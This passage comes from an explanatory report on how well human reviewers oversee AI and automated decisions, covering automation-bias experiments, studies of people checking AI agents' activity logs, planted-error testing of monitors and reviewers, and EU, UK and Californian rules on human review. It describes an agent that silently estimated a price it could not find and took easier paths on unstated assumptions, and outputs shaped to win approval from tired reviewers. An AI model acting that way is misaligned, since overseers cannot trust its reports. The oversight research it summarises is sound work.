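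The results are mixed. According to a summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, forcing designs have reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations have. But when 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatry, three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

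The main drawback of judging first is the extra time it takes. The German graders who tried to grade every answer before looking at the AI's grade soon gave up. If a caseworker needs twelve minutes to assess an application herself and three to check a mark, judging first at least quadruples the work. An office could instead require it for a random tenth of applications, which would raise the average from three minutes to about four. This would give the office a set of judgements that the marks had not influenced, though it would not protect the other nine-tenths.

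Accuracy can also suffer. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study lost more accuracy by overturning correct recommendations than they gained by overturning wrong ones. Someone who has already committed to an answer may be even slower to give it up.

### Questions that make people stop and think

An approach that takes less effort is to show the output and then ask the reviewer a pointed question about it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* tested this with 214 people who reviewed an AI writing assistant's plans and drafts. One group answered quiz questions about the assumptions behind steps in the plan. A second picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed. A third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

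In the raw results, the assumptions group judged the work most accurately and the what-if group least accurately. The difference between them was statistically significant, but neither differed clearly from the group that got no questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the ranking reversed. The assumptions group's odds of a correct judgement were then less than half those of the group that got no questions (odds ratio 0.45).

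The adjusted model also made the tasks with planted errors look easier, although people had done worse on them. Both reversals would make sense if right and wrong answers were swapped in the model by mistake, but the paper doesn't mention this happening. If it did happen, the assumptions questions helped more than the raw results suggest; otherwise, they may have done harm. The paper recommends the questions, but employers should wait for a second trial before using them.

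The questions did not noticeably increase the overall mental effort participants reported. Participants rated the combination of both kinds of question most helpful, although it did not lead to better judgements than the assumptions questions alone. Asking staff which prompt they like is therefore a poor way to choose one.

### Explanations and activity logs

An explanation gives a reviewer something to check besides the output, but people may treat its mere presence as a sign that the output is right. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. It also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A caseworker can quickly check an explanation such as "income includes two payslips dated 14 March", but to check "housing history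 raised the score" she would have to redo much of the assessment.

The main explanation an AI agent gives of its work is a log of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people can check such logs. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and records its plan, its actions and regular screenshots.

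In the first study, participants worked with the agent on three tasks. Adding a pizza to an online order went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, and collecting tuna recipes went wrong in five of ten. The third task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of twelve attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. The information was often in the log, but participants found the log long and repetitive. One participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

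The second study tested three types of shorter summary for finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A "citation" version described the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Correct judgements when the agent was wrong | Correct judgements when the agent was right | Average time |
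|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little else. The specification did best but took over two minutes longer. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the difference.

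For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the specification. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each one to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each checked four outputs with the new interface and four with a version of the old one. Half of the outputs were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the averages in the paper.

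| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right outputs accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong output (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% (two more correct judgements out of 48, both on outputs that were correct). Participants caught no more errors, but they caught them about 40 seconds faster, though with so few people this could be chance. They were also more confident when they missed an error. That could be harmful at work, because someone who feels sure has little reason to ask a colleague.

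The green tick for a met requirement may have contributed. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and followed the agent's account, so the interface showed a tick even when the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met. A commercial product would probably have the same weakness, since it would have to generate the ticks automatically. Participants could also search the web and redo the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces.

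### Practising on known errors

The tendency to miss rare targets, called the low-prevalence effect, is hard to prevent. Researchers have filmed people as they searched, made them wait before answering, and shown them which parts of an image they had not looked at, but none of these removed the effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had more success with practice on known targets (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 2026).

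In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. Only one image in ten contained a T. In one condition, students also did 50 practice images midway through, half of which contained a T, and learned after each whether they had been right. This resembles a training session with known errors. In another condition, the researchers mixed 50 extra images containing a T into the ordinary work, again with feedback. Both methods reduced missed targets in the ordinary images (p < 0.001), and false alarms stayed rare.

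The students spent about 8% longer on images without a T (2.99 seconds instead of 2.76), and the 50 extra images increased the number they had to examine by a fifth. A later experiment suggested that the practice worked because it made targets seem more common, rather than because of the feedback.

Students who had to look for both a T and an O improved mainly on whichever letter appeared more often in the practice images. Eye tracking suggested that practice drew their attention towards shapes like the practised target, without making them inspect more of the image. If this carries over to office work, benefits staff trained to find duplicated payslips will get better at finding them, but may remain just as likely to miss an outdated income limit.

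General training in AI does not fully protect people from being misled by wrong advice, since the doctors in the earlier ChatGPT trial had received such training and were still misled.

### Planting test errors in live work

Airports already show baggage screeners fake threats during live work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe systems that insert pictures of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Many countries require this, partly to identify screeners who miss too many of the fake threats. The researchers warn that some of the pictures look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective.

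US clinical laboratories similarly have to test samples whose results the regulator knows and the laboratory does not. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden security hole, in the work of AI companies' own agents. Outside testers have already tested the companies' automated monitors this way, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind them. The paper adds that such tests probably overstate how often reviewers catch flaws, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

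An office can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss, which it can't do from an ordinary log. Suppose it plants 40 errors in a year and its reviewers catch 20. If they also find 10 real errors, and the real ones are as hard to spot as the planted ones, there were probably about 20 real errors in total (10 divided by 0.5), so about 10 were missed. This estimate is rough because, with only 40 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%, which would put the total between 15 and 28 real errors.

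The office must remove every planted error before it affects an applicant. It also can't plant a kind of error that nobody there has thought of.

### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

Reviewers can use a confidence score to decide where to look harder, and some organisations use it to decide which cases a person sees at all. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a similar design for software agents, in which an agent that is unsure can request human input and a coordinating program decides whether to pass the request on. The paper warns that reviews get worse when requests are too frequent or rushed.

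The method works well if most of the system's mistakes are among its uncertain outputs. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs with 60 errors, 40 of them among the 100 outputs it is least sure about. A reviewer who corrects half of all errors and introduces errors into 2% of correct outputs would fix 20 errors in those 100 and add about one. Checking the other 900 as well would fix 10 more errors but add about 18, so it is better to leave them unchecked if all errors do equal harm.

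Reviewing only the uncertain outputs fails when the system is confidently wrong, as the hospital algorithm could be about a very ill patient with low bills. If a design error puts only 10 of the 60 mistakes among the uncertain outputs, the same reviewer fixes five and never sees the other 50. The office can guard against this by having experts thoroughly check a random sample of the confident outputs. Even if only 20 of the 900 were wrong, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 90% of the time.

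Relying on workers to notice when they need to look harder has the same weakness. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes faulty in hidden ways. They often missed the hidden faults but were still highly confident, because they ran general checks that could not reveal those faults.

### Changing the reviewer's screen over a semester

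Most of these trials lasted about an hour. A study by Faas and colleagues, published in October 2026, followed eight tutors doing a real reviewing job for three months. The tutors taught on a university statistics course in Germany where 159 students could discuss exercises with an AI assistant. Each tutor had to read at least five conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

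In week nine, the researchers introduced six changes. Tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors and send messages to students. They also received comments on their own reviews. The researchers turned the tutors' recurring comments into standing instructions for the assistant, mainly to keep explanations short and give less away in hints.

Tutors liked choosing which conversations to read, and sharing them created what one called "a sense of community". Seven of the eight rated their sense of competence at the task higher than before, and the eighth rated it the same. But the work was still repetitive, and tutors still did not know whether their comments made a difference. Seven rated their connection with other people through the task the same as before or lower, and ratings of how tolerable the work was fell slightly. The tutors had used the new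 screen for only about three weeks, near the end of a busy semester.

The study did not measure whether tutors caught more errors, and could hardly have done so, because nobody had defined what counted as an error. Tutors noticed that they were asking for opposite things in different conversations and wanted a common standard. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can display a standard and help people discuss it, but somebody responsible for the assistant has to set it.

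### Proposals for protecting judgement and skill

Even a well-designed screen may not help a reviewer who has lost the skill to judge what is on it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed outputs, developers treat those approvals as signs of success, and training then produces more such outputs.

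They propose remedies drawn from earlier research but have not tested them as a package. To maintain skill, they suggest that staff regularly do the underlying task without AI. To limit fatigue, they propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long or high-stakes work. They would also bar anyone who benefits from an approval from serving as a reviewer, and remove productivity targets that discourage careful reading. These measures have the advantage of not relying on reviewers to notice their own fatigue.

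Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking how quickly reviewers work and how often they disagree with the system. Falling review times with a steady approval rate could mean that a reviewer is paying less attention or that a new employee has learned the job. Planted errors would help distinguish the two, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse it to rate staff. Reviewers may also learn to score well on these measures instead of checking better.

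"Human Design Choices in AI Systems and the Limits of Worker Oversight" considers the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must follow and authorise as they happen. That difference is real, but it does not show how fast skills decline. The Polish colonoscopy study is among the better evidence on that, but its findings have other possible explanations. Regular unaided work is still a precaution that takes fairly little time, since one half-day a fortnight is 5% of a full-time employee's hours.

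### Which remedies reveal a design error

Most of these remedies make one person look harder at one output, so they mainly help with case errors such as a duplicated payslip.

Explanations can reveal a design error if the fault is visible in a single case. If Rotterdam's caseworkers had seen "comment field contains text" among the facts that raised a score, they could have objected at once. But people who see a fault may not act on it, as the European Commission's hiring experiment showed.

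People can notice other faults only by comparing cases. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noticed that their agent assumed a family lived in Washington State when it looked up prices for a children's museum, but not for the aquarium. The museum listed all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's website required visitors to tick a box to claim residency. Each assumption could seem reasonable on its own, but together they suggest that the agent took whichever path was easier.

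Some remedies produce records that make such comparisons possible. If staff judged a random tenth of applications before seeing the mark, or checked a random sample of confident outputs, the records could show that staff and the system disagree much more about one group than another. An analyst would still have to find out which was right, because staff can be biased too, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were. The tutors' comments led to a change in the assistant's instructions only because somebody collected them and looked for recurring themes.

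### Influence over the design itself

Workers might achieve more by helping to choose an AI system's design than by checking its outputs afterwards. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports an experiment for the OECD in three German manufacturing firms on algorithmic management, which is software that helps to direct or evaluate staff. Workers took part in a simulation of such a system, and the researchers altered its design in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed the options and agreed on a design that they believed would keep the productivity gains and improve jobs.

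This is encouraging, but the agreement rested on the participants' own assessment of a simulation. Milanez calls for studies with more people, industries and countries. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, an opinion article by Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), states the result more strongly, saying that consultation "preserved productivity gains while improving job quality". Their argument about timing doesn't depend on that claim. They point out that workers who hear about a system shortly before it is installed have no real influence, and they want collective bargaining to cover its design. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, 2024) similarly describes negotiations within firms over a system's goals and how it produces and uses data.

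The experiment did not test whether consulted workers find design errors, or compare consultation with better checking. The hospital algorithm is the closest comparison so far, although it involved two different measures. Doctors who reviewed referred patients one at a time corrected very little of the bias, while replacing the algorithm's target removed most of it. But researchers with access to thousands of records found the fault in the target. Doctors could have told the designers early on that some very ill patients generate few bills, but the designers would still have needed the records to learn how much this mattered.

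## What laws and regulators require of a human reviewer

Employers can usually choose whether to redesign a reviewer's screen or consult staff before buying a system, but they have less choice about whether to have a reviewer at all. Legislators in Europe and California require a person to be involved when automated outputs are used for certain decisions, and regulators have begun to describe what that person must be able to do. Experiments on reviewers give reason to doubt that they can meet these requirements.

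### When a person's involvement counts

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

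EU regulators' guidelines on Article 22 require human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". An organisation therefore cannot escape the rules on "solely" automated decisions by paying somebody to click "approve" and then claiming that a person decided. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), takes up that test in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation paper for the people who organise and carry out reviews.

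AP acknowledges that nobody has fully defined "meaningful", so it offers practical questions, starting with what a reviewer may take into account. The reviewer must be able to consider everything relevant to the decision, which can include facts the algorithm never had. If she can't, the decision may still count as solely automated even though she signed it. AP's examples are mostly errors in individual cases. In one, a misplaced comma makes an amount look like fraud. In another, an address field is empty because the person's address is protected. In a third, an algorithm marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer sees that he was at the dentist.

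Other examples in the paper concern pressure on the reviewer. In one, an interviewer thinks a candidate lacks leadership qualities, but an algorithm has given the candidate a 9 based on a cover letter, and the interviewer finds an impression harder to defend than a number. In another, a firm that handles insurance claims tells both its designers and its reviewers not to decide for the policyholder too often. Those reviewers may have all the facts and a working "reject" button, but their employer has limited in advance how often they can use it. AP does not recommend unlimited discretion, because reviewers have their own biases and a request for more information can burden the applicant.

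In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a person whom a lender then refused a loan. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and treated the weights as a trade secret. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court was worried about a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency, which could explain it, would otherwise have had no duty to do so.

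Under the ruling, if an office buys its scores and its caseworkers nearly always follow an "investigate" mark, the mark itself may legally count as the decision, provided that an investigation affects the applicant seriously enough. A delay of several weeks in income support might well be serious enough. But the Court did not define "strongly", and a regulator would need records of what the reviewers looked at, as well as the override rate, to judge whether a case qualifies.

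*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, suggests that organisations should presume a system is operating on its own when staff rely heavily on its recommendations, and build in safeguards accordingly. This more cautious approach would cover what Wagner calls quasi-automation. The paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, so the presumption is advice. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but often followed the tool, though that alone does not prove that it influenced them.

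Much of the paper lists assumptions that EDPS considers false. One is that a system will hand unusual cases to a person. A system can do this only if its designers have given it a way to recognise such cases and pass them on. EDPS cites a symptom checker from Babylon Health that advised patients of Britain's National Health Service. According to a 2018 report by the care regulator, it sometimes failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks.

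Another assumption is that overseers have the authority to act. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades based on each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Using schools' past results was a design choice that affected students across the country, so statisticians with access to the whole method were best placed to question it. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual demanded non-disclosure agreements on terms the society could not accept.

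### A fine for leaving people out

Uber received the largest penalty so far for automated decisions about workers. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined it €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French data protection authority, CNIL. The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The AP handled it because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands. The AP had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU.

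The decision, dated 17 August 2026, covers events from 2018 to 2022. AP found that Uber had temporarily deactivated drivers it suspected of fraud, and had temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. It found no human intervention in these decisions, which affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn. Sterling reports for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the grounds for suspecting fraud included taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them.

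Uber disputes the facts and the amount of the fine, and says it will appeal. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and a chance to contest a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing the 126 in Europe who lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year out of five and one of the two grounds, so it gives little idea of how many drivers lost income through temporary suspensions. The size of the fine doesn't measure the harm either, because AP calculated it as a fraction of Uber's turnover in 2025. Sterling notes that courts often reduce or reverse such fines after years of appeals.

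Uber's point about contesting a suspension concerns review after the suspension has taken effect. A driver suspended on Monday who gets a human review on Thursday has had no income in between. Under Article 22, later review can be a safeguard when an exception permits an automated decision, but it does not make the original decision a human one.

The case offers little guidance for the benefits office, because AP found that nobody had reviewed the decisions. A regulator would have a harder time judging an office where somebody opens each file for forty seconds and agrees with the system's output.

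### Separate duties for the supplier and the employer

The EU's AI Act tries to make human review work by placing duties on both the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. These duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment, education and access to public benefits.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the wording in force since July 2026, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The supplier of the hiring software would have to make clear that transcripts get worse with unfamiliar accents and give the recruiter a way to set the ranking aside.

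The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to follow the supplier's instructions. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and make sure any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend use. An employer must also tell affected workers and their representatives before it uses the system at work.

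This division of duties roughly matches what each party can control. A recruiter's employer cannot redesign the ranking software, and the supplier cannot reduce the recruiter's workload. The division works less well for automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's outputs. The Act mentions this bias only among the provider's duties, requiring the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The employer controls many of those causes, such as targets, queues and the likely reaction to an override. Awareness alone may also achieve little, as Wu and colleagues' survey of developers suggested.

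Article 26 sets no maximum number of cases per reviewer and no minimum time per case. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, observes that firms asked for proof of oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. A chart showing that the recruiter reports to the head of personnel is not evidence that he has ever rejected a ranking or would be allowed to.

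The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. An inspector can easily check compliance by asking for two names and two records. The rule also suits the task, because a person can compare two photographs without knowing how the software works.

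As of December 2026, none of these duties applies. Most of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), dated 8 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Articles 14 and 26. Stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and essential services must comply from 2 December 2027, and systems built into certain regulated products from 2 August 2028.

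One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A supplier that follows an official standard is presumed to have met the corresponding legal requirement. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Suppliers therefore still have no official standard detailing what "effectively overseen" requires of a screen or a stop button.

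### Protection for the person who overrides

A reviewer with formal authority to override a decision may still expect to be punished for using it. The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive addresses this for companies that organise work through an app or website, such as ride-hailing and food delivery firms. Article 10 requires that the people who oversee a platform's automated systems have the competence, training and authority to do so, including the authority to override automated decisions. It also protects them from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for exercising their functions. The protection therefore covers investigating or overriding a decision and reporting a problem.

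The directive also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. This is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR, which has exceptions for contracts and consent, and would plainly cover the kind of deactivations AP attributes to Uber. EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

A benefits caseworker or a hospital radiologist gets no such protection from it, because neither works for a platform. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to give overseers authority but does not ban punishing them for using it. Even on a platform, a reviewer might struggle to prove why she was punished. If she rejects many outputs, she will also tend to close fewer cases per day, and a manager can cite that as the reason.

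### Britain and California

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but in February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, a test that regulators already used and that is now part of the statute. An organisation applying the test must consider how far it reached the decision by profiling. Failing the test has milder consequences than before, because organisations may now fully automate most significant decisions as long as they tell people about them and allow them to respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

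California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026, requires human review only for discipline and dismissal at work, but it gives the reviewer a more specific task. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If it relies primarily on one, it must have a person corroborate the decision. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the final text.

| | United Kingdom | California |
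|---|---|---|
| Decisions that the review rules cover | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | Discipline and dismissal of employees |
| When a person must step in | In most cases, after the decision, if the affected person asks | Before the decision, if the employer relies primarily on the output |
| Material for the review | Not specified | The data behind the output, or other relevant information |
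| Who can enforce the rule | The data protection regulator, and individuals through the courts | The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |
| Fines | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $500 per violation |
| In force | Since February 2026 | From 1 July 2027 |

If the Californian reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if the employer cannot corroborate it, the employer may not use it for the decision. This gives her real power, but the requirement for what she must consult is weak. The statute lets her corroborate the decision with either the data that produced the output or other information, which may include personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and interviews. The employer can therefore satisfy the law by having her check the output only against the data that produced it.

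Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing 100 packers for low output, and 20 of the recommendations are wrong. In 5 cases, the system treated a part-time shift as a full one. In the other 15, a faulty scanner failed to record parcels the packer had handled. A reviewer who checks the scan log and the recorded hours can find the first 5 errors. The log will appear to confirm the other 15 recommendations because it omits the same parcels. To find those errors, she would have to speak to the packers or their supervisor, which the law permits but does not require.

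Legislators had considered a more demanding rule. *SB 947* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill as it stood in June, describes a duty to conduct an "independent investigation". That version also covered independent contractors and the deactivation of their accounts, whereas the final duties refer to employees, discipline and termination. In early September, *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a guide from the law firm CDF Labor Law, told employers that a manager would need to review evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. The statute lists these only as examples of what a reviewer may use, so an employer that follows the guide will run a more thorough review than the law requires.

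The trigger is also open to dispute. If a manager treats the output as one factor among several, the employer has no duty to corroborate it or notify the worker. SB 947 partly compensates by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows in a legal proceeding that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But a worker who never receives a notice may not know that a system was involved.

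The final version of SB 947 contains no private right of action, so workers can't sue under it, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. Earlier drafts, collected in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), let workers bring their own claims for damages, but legislators removed that clause. A worker can complain to the Labor Commissioner, whose office may or may not take up the case. If it does, an employer that dismissed 200 people without any review would face fines of $100,000, counting one violation per person. Courts can also order injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees, so the total could be much higher. Unions can agree to waive the law in a collective agreement that provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

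SB 947 forbids retaliation against employees who use their rights under it or allege a violation. This would probably protect a reviewer who reported her employer to the Labor Commissioner. The protection is less clear for a reviewer who only refused to corroborate an output, because the list of protected acts does not mention reviewers.

### Whether review makes bad systems acceptable

Green objects to the whole approach. His 2022 survey covered 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills, official guidance, and manuals and court cases on criminal risk scores and the Allegheny tool. Twenty of them, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Others demand more, as in Washington State, which lets agencies use facial recognition for certain high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

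Green finds that these policies are based on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that they rarely cite evidence for it. He concludes from the research, which is mostly discouraging, that requiring human oversight makes a faulty or controversial algorithm look safe enough to adopt. The agency can point to the caseworker as a safeguard, and both the agency and its supplier can blame her when something goes wrong. On this view, a rule that fails to protect people is worse than no rule, because it weakens the case for rejecting the system.

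He proposes that institutions do the main check before an algorithm is used, rather than banning algorithms or letting them decide alone. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and cite evidence that the planned human oversight works. Adding a reviewer would not justify using an algorithm that violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy. The agency would then have to publish its justification, and the public would have to review and approve it before the agency could use the algorithm.

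In Amsterdam, the Participation Council could not stop the pilot. Green's scheme would have required the city to get public approval first, though a wider public might have sided with the city. The scheme could also favour existing practice. Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased too, and nobody had ever required the city to justify its use of them in writing. A fair procedure would hold the current method to the same standard as its proposed replacement.

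Defenders of individual review can reply that Green measures it against the wrong goal, because Article 22 protects the person whose case is under review. If a misplaced comma has made her look like a fraudster, a reviewer who can see the comma helps her a great deal, even if reviewers as a group do not raise the system's average accuracy. AP describes human reviewers as protection against machine errors and "digital rigidity". The Allegheny screeners who investigated families with wrongly low scores provided some of that protection. Green himself accepts that decisions involving ethical and contextual judgement call for a person.

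The reply works for applicants whose problem is visible in their own file and whose reviewer has the time and authority to act on it. It does not answer Green's complaint that agencies and legislators defend the whole system by claiming that the reviewer makes it fair. An agency can have a caseworker correct commas without making that claim about its fraud model.

The AI Act, which was only a proposal when Green wrote, makes a weaker claim for human oversight than many of the policies he surveyed. Article 14 presents oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after the supplier has met the Act's other requirements. The Act also contains a limited version of the written justification Green proposes. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended text, public bodies and some private firms must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental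 rights before they first use it. They must identify the groups it may harm, the specific risks, and their arrangements for oversight and complaints, and then notify an authority of the results. They do not have to show that the oversight works, and nobody has to approve the assessment before they use the system.

### Which rules reach the target, the data and the threshold

Most of the duties above concern a single output. An applicant who wins a challenge under Article 22 gets a new decision, but the same model scores the next applicant. AP's paper does not cover whether an algorithm is appropriate for a process or whether the data are suitable for it. It does warn that close attention to the review can hide the larger problem that the decision itself is unethical or that the organisation should not be using an algorithm for it.

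The AI Act also regulates how systems are designed. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for possible biases and gaps, and to consider what the data are supposed to measure. The technical documentation must record the main design choices and what the system is meant to optimise. If such rules had applied to the American hospital software, someone would have had to write down the assumption that spending measures medical need. In Rotterdam, someone would have had to account for training records that included only 52 people under 27.

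A documented assumption may still go unquestioned. Providers will carry out the conformity check themselves for most stand-alone high-risk systems, and the full documentation is for the authorities, not the recruiter or caseworker. A hospital supplier could have accurately recorded cost as its target and sincerely defended that choice because hospitals measure cost well. The documentation rule would mainly have helped an inspector find that choice.

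The Act covers thresholds in less detail. Providers must state how accurate their system is, which depends partly on the threshold, but the Act does not prescribe how to choose one. A deployer that substantially modifies a system takes on the provider's duties. But if the provider expected customers to adjust the threshold, a manager who lowered it from 0.5 to 0.2 would probably not have substantially modified the system, even though the change might double the number of people under investigation.

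Discrimination law can apply to a design choice because of its effects. SB 947, for example, bars employers from using an automated system to violate civil rights laws or to infer an employee's protected characteristics. A model that unlawfully disadvantages one group remains unlawful even if people review its outputs. But proving the disadvantage usually requires figures for whole groups, and SB 947 entitles a worker only to a description of her own data.

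The Platform Work Directive most clearly connects finding a pattern to changing the system. Platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. If an evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination or that decisions have infringed workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent a recurrence, including changing the system or ending its use where appropriate. The platform could use a reviewer's individual corrections in that evaluation if it keeps them.

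Even this duty depends on finding discrimination or a breach of rights. A threshold can send far too many people to investigators even if it treats every group alike. Amsterdam's pilot sent too many and was also biased. None of these laws sets a limit on how many needless investigations an office may accept to catch one more overpayment.
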